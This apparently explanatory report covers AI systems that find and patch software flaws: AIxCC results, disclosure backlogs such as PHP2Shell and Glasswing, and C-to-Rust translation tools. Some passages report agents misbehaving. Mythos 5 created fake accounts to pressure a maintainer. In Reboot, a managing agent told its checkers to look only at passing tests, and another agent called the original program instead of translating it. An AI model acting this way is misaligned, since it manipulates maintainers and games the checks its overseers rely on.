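Theori's RoboDuck would have beaten Trail of Bits' Buttercup by seven points without the penalties for errors. Much of RoboDuck's penalty came from Theori's choice to risk submitting patches without a proof of vulnerability. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) compared the teams' strategies, based on interviews, before the results were known. Theori would submit up to two patches without a proof for every patch that had one, while Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits never submitted a patch without a proof. Theori could have changed this rule without changing its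 agents. Zhang and colleagues found that RoboDuck's wrong patches came in bursts on one or two projects, probably because parallel runs produced too many patches for the same flaw.

RoboDuck found six more planted flaws than Buttercup and spent less, but this doesn't clearly favour agents, because RoboDuck had longer to find them. Buttercup's score levelled off after the third of the competition's seven phases and RoboDuck's after the fourth. RoboDuck also earned the most points for proving flaws in Java programs. Atlantis came third there, but it had silently failed on every Java challenge based on Apache POI, a library for reading office documents. Seven of the 23 planted Java flaws were in that library.

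Atlantis's large lead is just as hard to interpret. Atlantis spent more than twice as much as Buttercup, used different models and kept running throughout. The teams that spent the most on models mostly scored the highest, but a system that stops early also stops spending. A fair comparison of the designs would require running them on the same machines with the same models and budgets, which nobody did in the competition.

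### Full disks and lost patches

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the gap in scores. Many of these researchers belong to Team Atlanta, whose system was the most stable, but the other teams also report stability problems.

The network-analysis program Wireshark probably caused the trouble at both Buttercup and RoboDuck. It came with 47 test drivers that each took up about 21 gigabytes once built, or about a terabyte in total, which was enough to crash a system that did not manage its disks carefully. The teams' logs were too incomplete to confirm this explanation.

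The cause is clearer for some of the others. The machine that scheduled jobs for Lacrosse, the last-placed system, ran out of memory and never recovered. After that, the system produced only proofs of vulnerability for a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 planted flaws, almost as many as Atlantis, but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted its results. It earned 14 points for patches, compared with 171 for Atlantis. Shellphish set its model budget incorrectly, and its system used only $2,900 of the $50,000 available.

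Other systems lost points because their rules for checking results did not fit every case. One flaw in systemd, a program that starts and manages services on Linux, crashed the software only on the second attempt. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some systems tried it once and threw away a valid proof. In another project, five flaws were in the same large function and differed only by line number, so systems that grouped crashes by function counted them as one.

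Zhang and colleagues ran fuzzing without any AI and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. In their patch re-test, the two coding agents each repaired about half of the 63. They estimate that a system that applied these standard techniques reliably would have placed in the top three. Their conditions were favourable, since they fuzzed only the test drivers that could reach a planted flaw, combined the results of three runs and gave the patching agents a valid proof for every flaw. Still, the estimate is plausible, because Buttercup came second with 19 successful patches.

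Language models nevertheless helped find many more flaws. Fuzzing alone found four of the 23 flaws planted in Java programs, which often accept only carefully structured input. Six of the seven systems found between seven and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Models could work out from the source code what a valid spreadsheet or encoded web address looked like, then write one that triggered the flaw.

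### Who should keep the jobs running

Atlantis is the best evidence so far that ordinary software can coordinate a very large number of short AI jobs. It made nearly 700,000 model calls over six days with no person or agent in charge. But its engineers had anticipated many of the problems, and the organisers' three unscored practice rounds between April and June 2025 had exposed faults that would have caused failures in the final. Theori says that much of the work of building such a system goes into supporting code, and that this code caused most of the failures Theori had to fix.

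The failures in the final were surprises of the kind that Soares thinks require persistence, and some systems never recovered. But fixing a full disk does not require an agent that pursues a goal for months. An on-call engineer could probably have cleared it within minutes if the competition's rules had allowed human help. A bank or a software foundation would have no reason to forbid such help, so these faults would do less damage there than they did in the competition, though they are still a good reason not to leave a system unattended.

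An AI system could also do some of the engineer's work. Zhang and colleagues suggest using language models to make the supporting code more robust, which no team tried. This could be another bounded subtask: when an alarm goes off, the harness could give a model the recent logs and let it choose from a short list of actions, such as deleting old builds, restarting a machine or skipping a project. The model would not need to know anything about the wider campaign, and its permissions could be limited to those actions.

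Silent failures are harder to handle this way because they set off no alarm. While Atlantis was failing on Apache POI, it kept sending routine signals that it was running. Keeping each project separate contained the failure but did not reveal it. A program could flag any project that has produced no results for several hours, but eight of the 48 scored projects contained no planted flaws, so a lack of results could also mean that there was little to find. The harness could distinguish these cases by planting a known flaw in a copy of each project and checking that the system finds it. Where no such test is possible, someone has to judge whether the results look normal.

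The competition is weaker evidence about projects that last months or years. The organisers chose the software, and the build instructions and machines stayed the same for six days. Over a longer period, developers change how programs are built, companies withdraw models, and cloud services change. Someone then has to adapt the harness, and what happened to the competition systems afterwards shows how soon that can become necessary.

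### After the competition

All seven teams open-sourced their systems. DARPA and ARPA-H, a US agency for health research, offered $1.4 million, or $200,000 per team, for building the technology into critical software. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half a year later, hardly anyone outside the original teams could use the systems. They depended on a cloud set-up that the organisers had since shut down, and one of them, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Each team had also built its own tools for tasks such as tracking model spending and testing patches, and had tied its methods together so closely that nobody could combine one team's bug finding with another's patching.

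Three teams had released versions of their systems that run on a single machine, including Trail of Bits, which had a laptop version at the time of the results. But the most successful system had no such version. Chin and colleagues, several of whom had helped build it, created a framework called OSS-CRS to make it usable outside the competition.

OSS-CRS prepares the analysis tools, builds the target program, and then runs the systems that find and patch bugs. It works with any of the more than 1,000 programs set up for OSS-Fuzz. Each system runs in its own containers, with limits on processors, memory and model spending. Systems exchange inputs, proofs and patches through shared folders rather than communicating directly, so the others can keep running if one crashes. OSS-CRS puts much of the supporting code that failed in the competition into a common layer, so engineers can fix it once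 for every system that uses it.

Chin and colleagues moved three of Atlantis's search modules to OSS-CRS. Each module took one person between one and a little over four days, and the main methods for finding flaws stayed almost unchanged. They then ran Atlantis on eight open-source projects, using one 32-core machine and spending up to 24 hours and $50 in model costs on each project. They found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. When they wrote up the results, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed a fourth, and not yet responded to the other six.

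In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, took on OSS-CRS. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that Team Atlanta had by then used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including PHP, a programming language, and memcached, which many websites use to store data temporarily. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members, Added AI Security Resources* (2026) lists OSS-CRS as a "Sandbox" project, OpenSSF's category for early-stage work.

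Other teams have applied their systems to real software. An OpenSSF podcast listed on longform.social covers work on the Linux kernel and on CUPS, a widely used printing system, and describes Buttercup as actively maintained. Members of the winning team later built Microsoft's MDASH.

These later projects allow human help, which the competition banned. Chin and colleagues reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to maintainers. According to Diecks, OpenSSF also plans to have people check vulnerability reports and patches before maintainers see them.

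## From finished patch to protected users

A finished patch does not protect anyone until the project accepts it and publishes a new version, and the people who run the software install that version. Systems such as Atlantis and CodeMender stop before most of this work begins.

A flaw in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, shows how long it can take to release a repair after a flaw is recorded. In 2026 the security firm Calif examined PHP as part of an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. Calif soon asked for an urgent meeting because it had a working attack, according to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). Two flaws were critical, and Alexandre Daubois of PHP's security team gives the dates for one of them in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026). The private record of the flaw dates from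 27 August. Developers proposed a repair 29 days later, revised it for another 23 days, and released it on 21 October, 55 days after the record began.

The repair was unusually large. When PHP ran out of memory, it could abandon a function halfway through, and nobody could make sure that every function was ready for that. The developers therefore changed the rule for the whole program, which meant editing 390 files. A harness that gives each run a single file could not have designed this repair, though it might have made some of the edits once someone else had designed it.

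### Deciding whether a report matters

The people who receive a report have to act first. On GitHub, a private report goes to whoever administers the project. *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, says the people who then assess the report, write the fix and publish the release are mostly unpaid volunteers. PHP has a small team of volunteers and paid developers, one of whom must read each report and try to reproduce the flaw before the team reaches a verdict, according to Daubois's *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026).

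Assessing a vulnerability report can take longer than fixing the flaw. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool with many billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he writes that assessing each report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Writing patches faster would therefore save curl little time.

Assessment is slow partly because a real crash may be harmless, for example if only the computer's owner can cause it. Stenberg thinks AI tools are great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding what matters for security. In February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports after receiving many AI-written ones about functions and crashes that did not exist. Reports kept coming and their quality improved, but good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. Several people also run the same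 tools and report the same flaw.

Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

A longer bug report does not necessarily make a flaw easier to assess. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, Bennée (2026) describes a report of nearly 4,000 words about QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another. The report came with its own test program and showed that QEMU shuts down if someone corrupts the data while a virtual machine is moving between computers. Bennée still could not tell whether the flaw was critical and thought a specialist would have to decide. The QEMU project used to send security reports through one volunteer. In June it opened them to more project members because that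 volunteer could no longer keep up. This spreads the work but also lets more people see unpatched flaws.

GitHub and Microsoft tested whether outsiders could do more of this work before contacting a project. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), Wolf and Cochran report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then reproduced the flaws and worked out how to fix them, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*, 2026). Only 14 of those fixes had reached a published release.

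The pilot suggests that a checked report with a proposed fix saves maintainers time. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick said it had previously taken 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a report. But the six projects all had funding from a GitHub security programme, and the pilot had no comparison group. It also relied on experts, who did much of the work that made the automatic scan's results useful.

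### How many reports lead to patches

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has produced the largest public record of what happens to software flaws after AI reports them. Anthropic gives partner companies access to Mythos Preview and uses its models to scan open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate findings in open-source code and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

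The figures for 2 November, from Anthropic's public dashboard, cover flaws of every severity:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
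| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The largest drop comes before any maintainer is involved. Outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. They had also confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had passed on after review. Some of those were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic attributes part of the gap to a lack of capacity, so the outside firms were a bottleneck too.

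Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, but they did not necessarily neglect all the rest. Many of the reports were recent, and projects conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those fixes and probably misses some. Reports that skipped the outside review may be wrong. A project may also decide that a real bug is not worth fixing, for example because attackers cannot normally reach the code.

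Some flaws were reported too recently to have been patched, but this explains only part of the shortfall. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's ledger of individual findings soon after an update in late August, when the ledger listed about 2,300 flaws as reported or fixed. Even if all 629 patches known by November were for those flaws, about 73% of the flaws still had no known patch more than two months later.

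The patches are also arriving slowly. Garrity gives the dashboard's count at that time as 421, so Anthropic learned of about three more patches per day between then and 2 November. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years. It could take much less time if many reports need no patch or if projects have fixed flaws without Anthropic noticing.

Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool called Claude Security, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies being able to change their own code without going through volunteer maintainers and a period of private disclosure. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic does not give the number of companies or the severity of the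 flaws. But the companies used a publicly available model, so a lack of access to Mythos Preview cannot be holding up open-source repairs.

In June, Schneier (2026) questioned Anthropic's figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He noted that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected readers to trust it. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, and anyone can check the details against it once Anthropic releases them. This makes it hard to invent or alter a finding afterwards, but outsiders can't judge whether the flaw was real until they have the details.

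Garrity's check partly supports Schneier's doubts. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard counted 421. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Projects had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat these comparisons. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates. These errors make the exact counts doubtful, but they do not suggest that patching is keeping up with discovery.

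The backlog might be temporary. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. It also reports that Linux creator Linus Torvalds sees signs that the surge in patches has peaked, while a security chief at Anthropic expects worse within months. Old code contains a finite number of flaws, but better models keep finding ones that earlier models missed, and developers keep writing new code.

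### When a project cannot agree on a fix

PHP's developers had known about one of the two critical flaws since 2024. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that they could not agree on how to fix it. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the bugs found in 2024 seemed impossible to exploit and so were not a priority. On either account, the developers' judgement about the flaw caused the delay, and writing patches faster would not have prevented it.

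Calif's working attack changed that judgement. Building such an attack is a bounded subtask, because running it against an isolated copy of the program shows clearly whether it works. AI can therefore speed up a decision by supplying evidence, even if people still make the decision. But attackers could use the demonstration if it leaked.

### Keeping a flaw secret until the release

While a project prepares a fix, the people who know about the flaw are supposed to keep it secret. They often include the finder, the maintainers, and the companies that package the software for others. PHP planned to publish its fixes on Thursday 22 October. Two days earlier, screenshots of an attack tool spread on social media, and a security company then confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP moved the release up by a day.

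One distributor, Chainguard, had shipped the fixes before the agreed time. Its chief executive argued that reports of attacks justified this, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) finds those reports unconvincing. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the release. If that is right, some attackers knew about the flaws before the leak, and each extra day of secrecy left users exposed without a fix.

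The leak also led to bad advice. Daubois found that the most commonly recommended temporary measure applied only to the other flaw. None of the articles he read mentioned the measure the official notice listed first for this flaw. A site owner who followed the popular advice might have felt safe while still open to attack.

Even an orderly release helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to do this. Arghire reports that mass activity against PHP began shortly after the patches came out. Once a fix is published, the people who run the software therefore have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

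### Fixes that never reach older versions

Many users stay on an older version of a program because a new one might break their own software. A project that still supports those versions has to copy each security fix into them, which developers call backporting. PHP published its October fixes for four versions at once but released nothing for earlier ones. Many servers still run outdated versions, and the faulty mechanism dates back much further than the four that were fixed, as Daubois notes.

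Some projects fix a flaw in their development code but never copy the fix even to their latest release. Because the fix is public, an attacker can learn of the flaw from the project's history and exploit it in the release. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, of Orca Security, said his scans had produced thousands of such results, including serious flaws in popular projects. He did not say how many he had confirmed.

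Nisimi often found these gaps through repair records that cited an official security notice, so the developers knew the repairs mattered for security. He blames neglected or broken automation, and says copying repairs to other versions remains manual because only the maintainers know which versions they still support.

Much of this job could be split into bounded subtasks. If a project kept a machine-readable list of supported versions, a harness could pair every security fix with each one. For each pair, a short AI run could adapt the patch, test it against the original attack and run that version's own tests. A maintainer would then only need to approve the result. Old code sometimes differs so much that the fix needs a new design, but the harness would still show that a fix was missing.

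### Installing patches without breaking things

A browser maker can send an update directly to its users, but a PHP fix usually reaches a server through a Linux distributor, a hosting company or a company's own technical staff, and each may have to rebuild and test it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fixed version and how to confirm that they had installed it.

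The emergency ended better than many had feared. Whittaker reports that the world largely avoided a wave of website hacks, and Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm was an overreaction. The alarm may have helped prevent the hacks, so the outcome does not show whether it was an overreaction.

Installing patches in haste can also disrupt systems. In mid-November, a series of outages hit US banks, airlines, technology companies and government agencies. The evidence linking them to security patches varies widely. The clearest case is the National Security Agency (NSA), which lost an internal network for classified information. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did not come back up after staff patched the PHP flaws. The NSA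 mentioned only scheduled maintenance.

The evidence about the banks is less direct. According to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner attributed their outages to botched patches. JPMorgan Chase described its problem only as a software bug. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. No public evidence connects the Federal Aviation Administration's failure, which grounded flights for more than four hours, to a security patch.

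Even very reliable patches will cause some failures if there are enough of them. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly release in July. If a company installed all the fixes, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important there, the company would have a 46% chance of at least one failure. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that technical teams lack time to test every update fully because attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime. Bank of America used 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed.

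Organisations can reduce the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few machines first, watching for trouble and then continuing or reversing the change. An ordinary program can run this process. But it takes time, and the machines still waiting for the update remain exposed. It also works poorly for a system with no safe copy to test on, such as an old payment system connected to many others.

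### Replacing old cryptography

The switch to post-quantum cryptography shows how much work can remain after a fix exists. Much of the internet's encryption depends on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. The US standards agency NIST published replacement methods in 2024, and since then the main task has been to install them everywhere.

That task became more urgent in December 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models. They withheld the details and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. On 2 December, according to The Record, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up the switch.

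An organisation must first find every program, certificate and device that uses the old methods. This search is easy to divide, because a harness can examine each program or machine separately. Replacing the old methods is harder to divide between organisations, because both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can stop accepting the old one. A bank therefore depends on its customers' software and its suppliers' schedules. Some devices also have old methods built into hardware that no update can change.

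Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Both companies have some of the best AI systems and full authority over their own code, yet they allow themselves months to make the switch. A hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff will probably need much longer.

### Where more agency would help

A long-running agent would be most useful when an installation goes wrong in an unexpected way. If a server doesn't restart after a patch, someone has to examine logs, form a theory, try a change and see what else it affects. Because each step depends on the last, a general coding agent with a few hours and access to the failed system could do this faster than a series of isolated runs. Its task would still end when the server worked again, so it would not need a goal that lasts for months.

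Following a flaw through disclosure takes months, but most of that time is spent waiting, so the work needs less persistence than it seems to. A program with a database can record which projects have replied, send reminders to those that have not, and start a new AI run with the whole discussion so far when a maintainer objects to a patch. PHP's 23 days of revision were probably harder to divide into short tasks, because a change to one part of the memory system could affect the design of the rest.

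Sorting incoming reports is better suited to bounded work. Scanning harnesses already reproduce flaws and remove duplicates, and a further run could check each report against the project's written rules about what counts as a vulnerability. The duplicates among Anthropic's reports show that finders could do more of this checking before they contact anyone. Until its errors are rare enough, AI should only set the order in which maintainers read reports and should not close any, because a mistaken rejection could hide a serious flaw.

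Making an agent more capable doesn't give it the right to change someone else's software. Maintainers can delegate some of that right, for example by letting a harness publish fixes that pass agreed tests, and companies can let low-risk machines update themselves. Where they don't want to, paying for more maintainers would help more than making AI more autonomous. The PHP Foundation has asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security work.

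An agent responsible for getting patches accepted might also treat a reluctant maintainer as an obstacle. Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer during an attack task, and an agent with a defensive goal could use the same tactic. Maintainers who suspected such pressure would have good reason to review every AI report more slowly. A fixed workflow that can send only one private report and a limited number of reminders is much less able to pressure maintainers.

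## Translating old C code into memory-safe Rust

Patches remove memory flaws one at a time and leave the program in a language that makes it easy to introduce new ones. Translating the program into a memory-safe language would remove the whole class of flaws. But translation is a far bigger job than patching, and its parts depend much more on one another, so it is a harder test of whether short-horizon, narrow systems are enough.

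### How a safer language prevents memory flaws

This function in C, the language of much critical software, copies a user's name and prints a greeting:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char copy[8];
    strcpy(copy, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", copy);
}
```

The array `copy` has room for seven letters and the zero byte that marks the end of a C string. If the name is "Elizabeth", the program writes two bytes past the end of the array, overwriting whatever is stored there. An attacker who supplies a much longer name may be able to overwrite data that controls what the program does next.

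A developer can patch this function by checking the length first, but every other function that copies text needs the same care. Rust stops a program with an error before it can write past the end of an array. The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, also rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. Programmers can bypass these protections only in blocks marked `unsafe`. Some tasks require such blocks, such as exchanging data with C code, but a translation full of them adds little safety.

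### The Great Refactor

*The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry, 2025), published by the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes a new nonprofit to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030. The nonprofit would have tens of staff and spend about $100 million. It would look for widely used libraries that have few maintainers but good tests, starting with areas such as code that reads files or network messages. The proposal's examples of costly memory flaws include Heartbleed, which let attackers read private data from servers that used the OpenSSL encryption library in 2014 and cost an estimated $500 million or more to clean up.

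The plan assumes that about 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code are memory errors, and that tests and expert review can show whether a translated library behaves like the original. It also assumes that general AI models will keep getting better at programming. Bradley and Sastry therefore advise against spending heavily on elaborate translation harnesses, because better models may solve part of the problem without them.

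The project would save an estimated $2 billion. This estimate assumes that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million. Avoiding one flaw would therefore save about $27,000 on average, so saving $2 billion would require the 100 million lines of code to contain about 74,000 memory flaws, or one in every 1,350 lines.

Nobody appears to have funded or started the project, and IFP's page still lists it among ideas that need people to build them. Smaller efforts have gone ahead. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of giflib, a library for GIF images. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the new version is as fast as the old one, but the rewrite also showed that AI translations still need human oversight. *Canonical backs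 Bristol PhD to automate C to Rust translation* (Daws, 2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is paying for a PhD on automating such translations.

### Translating one piece at a time

DARPA's TRACTOR research programme funds several teams to automate the translation of C into Rust. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of producing code that matches a skilled Rust developer's in quality and style. Intel's system, IDEAS, deliberately gives the model very little freedom. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) explain how it works in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*.

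Ordinary code first lists the program's functions, data structures and global variables, and sorts them so that each comes after the ones it depends on. If several depend on each other in a circle, the model translates them together.

For each piece, the harness selects the model's input: the C code, the full Rust version of any function the piece calls directly, a one-line summary of the inputs and outputs of other functions, and examples of C code that uses the piece. The model returns a Rust version, but it cannot choose what to translate next, decide where the code goes or run anything. The harness then compiles the result with a setting that forbids unsafe code, and prompts the model to try again if compilation fails.

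Next, the harness compares the new code with the original. The model writes a wrapper that lets C code call the Rust version, and the harness swaps the new piece into the old program and runs the tests. If a test fails, the model translates the piece again from scratch. This way, the harness can test the whole program after every step. The wrappers must contain unsafe code. The harness can remove them at the end, but then other C programs can no longer use the library.

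*CRISP & CLEAR* describes another TRACTOR system, built by the software company Galois and its partners. CRISP rewrites a program in many small steps and uses conventional program analysis to guide the model and discard bad changes. A companion tool, CLEAR, checks that the C and Rust versions behave the same way. Galois gives no success rates for either tool.

### Memory that two modules share

Translating piece by piece runs into trouble when several parts of a program use the same memory. Suppose a server keeps a record of each user's session. The network module creates and releases the records, and the logging module remembers one of them to report on later:

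```c
/* network module */
struct session { int bytes_sent; };
void close_session(struct session *s) { free(s); }

/* logging module */
struct session *watched;
void watch(struct session *s) { watched = s; }
void report(void) { printf("%d\n", watched->bytes_sent); }
```

Each function looks correct by itself, but if the network module closes the session before the logging module calls `report`, the program reads memory it has already released. The C code doesn't specify which module is responsible for the record or how long the record must last.

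In Rust, the programmer has to decide which part of the program owns each piece of memory. Each piece normally has one owner, and the program releases it when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the memory only while the owner still holds it, and the owner normally cannot change the memory while other code is borrowing it.

A harness that translates the network module first will probably make that module the sole owner of the record. When it reaches the logging module, a borrowed reference won't compile, because the network module has to keep updating the count and may close the session at any time. If the model cannot change earlier code, it can get the program to compile by giving the logging module its own copy of the record. The program is then memory-safe but wrong, because the copy's count never updates. If the server had sent nothing when `watch` ran, `report` prints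 0 from then on.

A better translation could let both modules own the record, so the program frees it only when both have finished with it. Or the logging module could store a session number and use it to look up the current count in the network module. Either way, the network module needs a different design, and the harness has to redo functions it had already translated and tested.

Arvinte and Cornelius describe this as a major problem for IDEAS, because a bad early choice about a data structure can spoil everything that depends on it. Showing the model how later C code uses the structure helps, but hundreds of functions may use it, which can be more than the model can read at once. IDEAS also converts each structure from C to Rust and back to check that no information is lost. The faulty design in the session example would pass that check, because the copy contains all the right fields.

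TRACTOR's tests introduce this difficulty gradually. According to *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026), the first set contains programs that do not request memory while running. The second set includes programs that do, and programs in which several parts can change the same data. It still excludes data structures that own one another in a circle and programs that do several things at once, so good scores on it are little evidence that a translator can handle the hardest code.

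### Splitting a program by feature

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system that translates interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Reboot doesn't translate one function at a time, because that would split up features such as error handling, which affect many files in an interpreter.

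Reboot's agents plan an order for the features, then remove features from the C program until only a minimal version is left. They translate that version into Rust and restore the features there one by one. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, the minimal version can only print fixed text. Each version is a complete program with its own tests, and the agents can redesign the Rust data structures whenever a new feature requires it.

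The researchers tested Reboot on six interpreters using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. They also wrote new tests that the agents never saw and had the same agents translate each program without splitting it by feature.

| Program | Lines of C | New tests passed | New tests passed without splitting | Hours with splitting | Model cost with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,332 | 79% | 72% | 36 | $714 |
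| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 79% | 67% | 28 | $463 |
| wren | 8,325 | 92% | 86% | 46 | $950 |
| picoc | 8,486 | 70% | 49% | 46 | $971 |
| mujs | 17,090 | 75% | 66% | 45 | $958 |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 62% | did not finish | 90 | $1,782 |

With splitting, all six translations passed every test the agents could see, and none contained unsafe code. But they failed between 8% and 38% of the new tests, far too many for a library that other software relies on. People stepped in 29 times across the six programs, for about five minutes each. Writing the new tests took people much longer, 10 to 20 hours per program.

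The security results were better. Wang and colleagues put 20 known vulnerabilities back into mujs and translated it again. The Rust version eliminated 14 of them and replaced the memory corruption in four others with less dangerous failures, such as crashes. The remaining two exhaust the program's memory for nested function calls, which Rust does not prevent. The translations were slower than the originals, though. For five of the six programs, a typical test took 28% to 51% longer.

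Splitting improved the results for every program, although each figure comes from a single run. On a standard JavaScript test suite, the split translation of mujs passed 84% of the tests that the C version passes, while the unsplit translation passed 36%. Without splitting, the agents never produced a working translation of pocketpy. In the first attempt, one agent called the original C program instead of translating it, and the managing agent later gave up. In the second, the managing agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed, and checkers offer little protection if the agent they check can rewrite their instructions like this.

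Reboot spent up to 90 hours on a program but checked its work at much shorter intervals. For mujs, it did at least 16 rounds of removing features and 17 of translating, so rounds averaged less than an hour and a half. Each set of features got a new managing agent, while an ordinary program kept track of the whole job. The agents had to plan and needed freedom to redesign code, but no single agent had to pursue the goal for days.

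### Larger ports

Arvinte and Cornelius tried IDEAS on a much larger program, a command-line tool built on libgit2, a library for Git version control. The program has about 112,000 lines of C. IDEAS used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate about 4,600 pieces at about 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total. One circle of dependencies contained 133 pieces.

The researchers ran no tests during the translation, to see how hard it would be to repair the result afterwards. The Rust version compiled without unsafe code, but some commands crashed immediately. In one place, the code compared the memory addresses of two objects instead of their contents, so the objects never matched. The model had also left some file functions as empty placeholders, which still compile.

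Developers using a coding agent fixed these problems with eight hours of human time and $6.50 in model costs. The program then completed its benchmark script without crashing, and one command gave exactly the right output on a large repository. These checks leave most of the program's behaviour untested.

Test feedback during translation helps weaker models most. TRACTOR's second set contains 80 programs of up to 3,000 lines. With GPT-5.4, IDEAS fully translated 63 of them without test feedback and 70 with it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it translated 73 without feedback and 75 with it. An agent can write tests for projects that lack suitable ones. Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests for the set's 68 libraries at a median cost of $4.20 per library, and these guided the translations as well as the experts' tests did.

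People have also directed general coding agents through large ports. In *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust as a full stack bioinformatics*, Henriksson reports using Claude and Codex to translate 35 packages of biology software in 11 weeks, producing an estimated 700,000 lines of Rust. At first, the agents left out most features and replaced algorithms with simpler ones. Henriksson then required one Rust function for each original function and built tools to compare the structure of the two versions. The agents also audited files one by one, but tests on real data revealed errors they had missed.

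The Rust translated from C was full of unsafe pointers and needed a second pass. For one 31,000-line image library, the first translation took ten hours and the second pass almost nine. Two attempts to translate BLAST, a program for comparing genetic sequences, failed, largely because much of its code generates other code.

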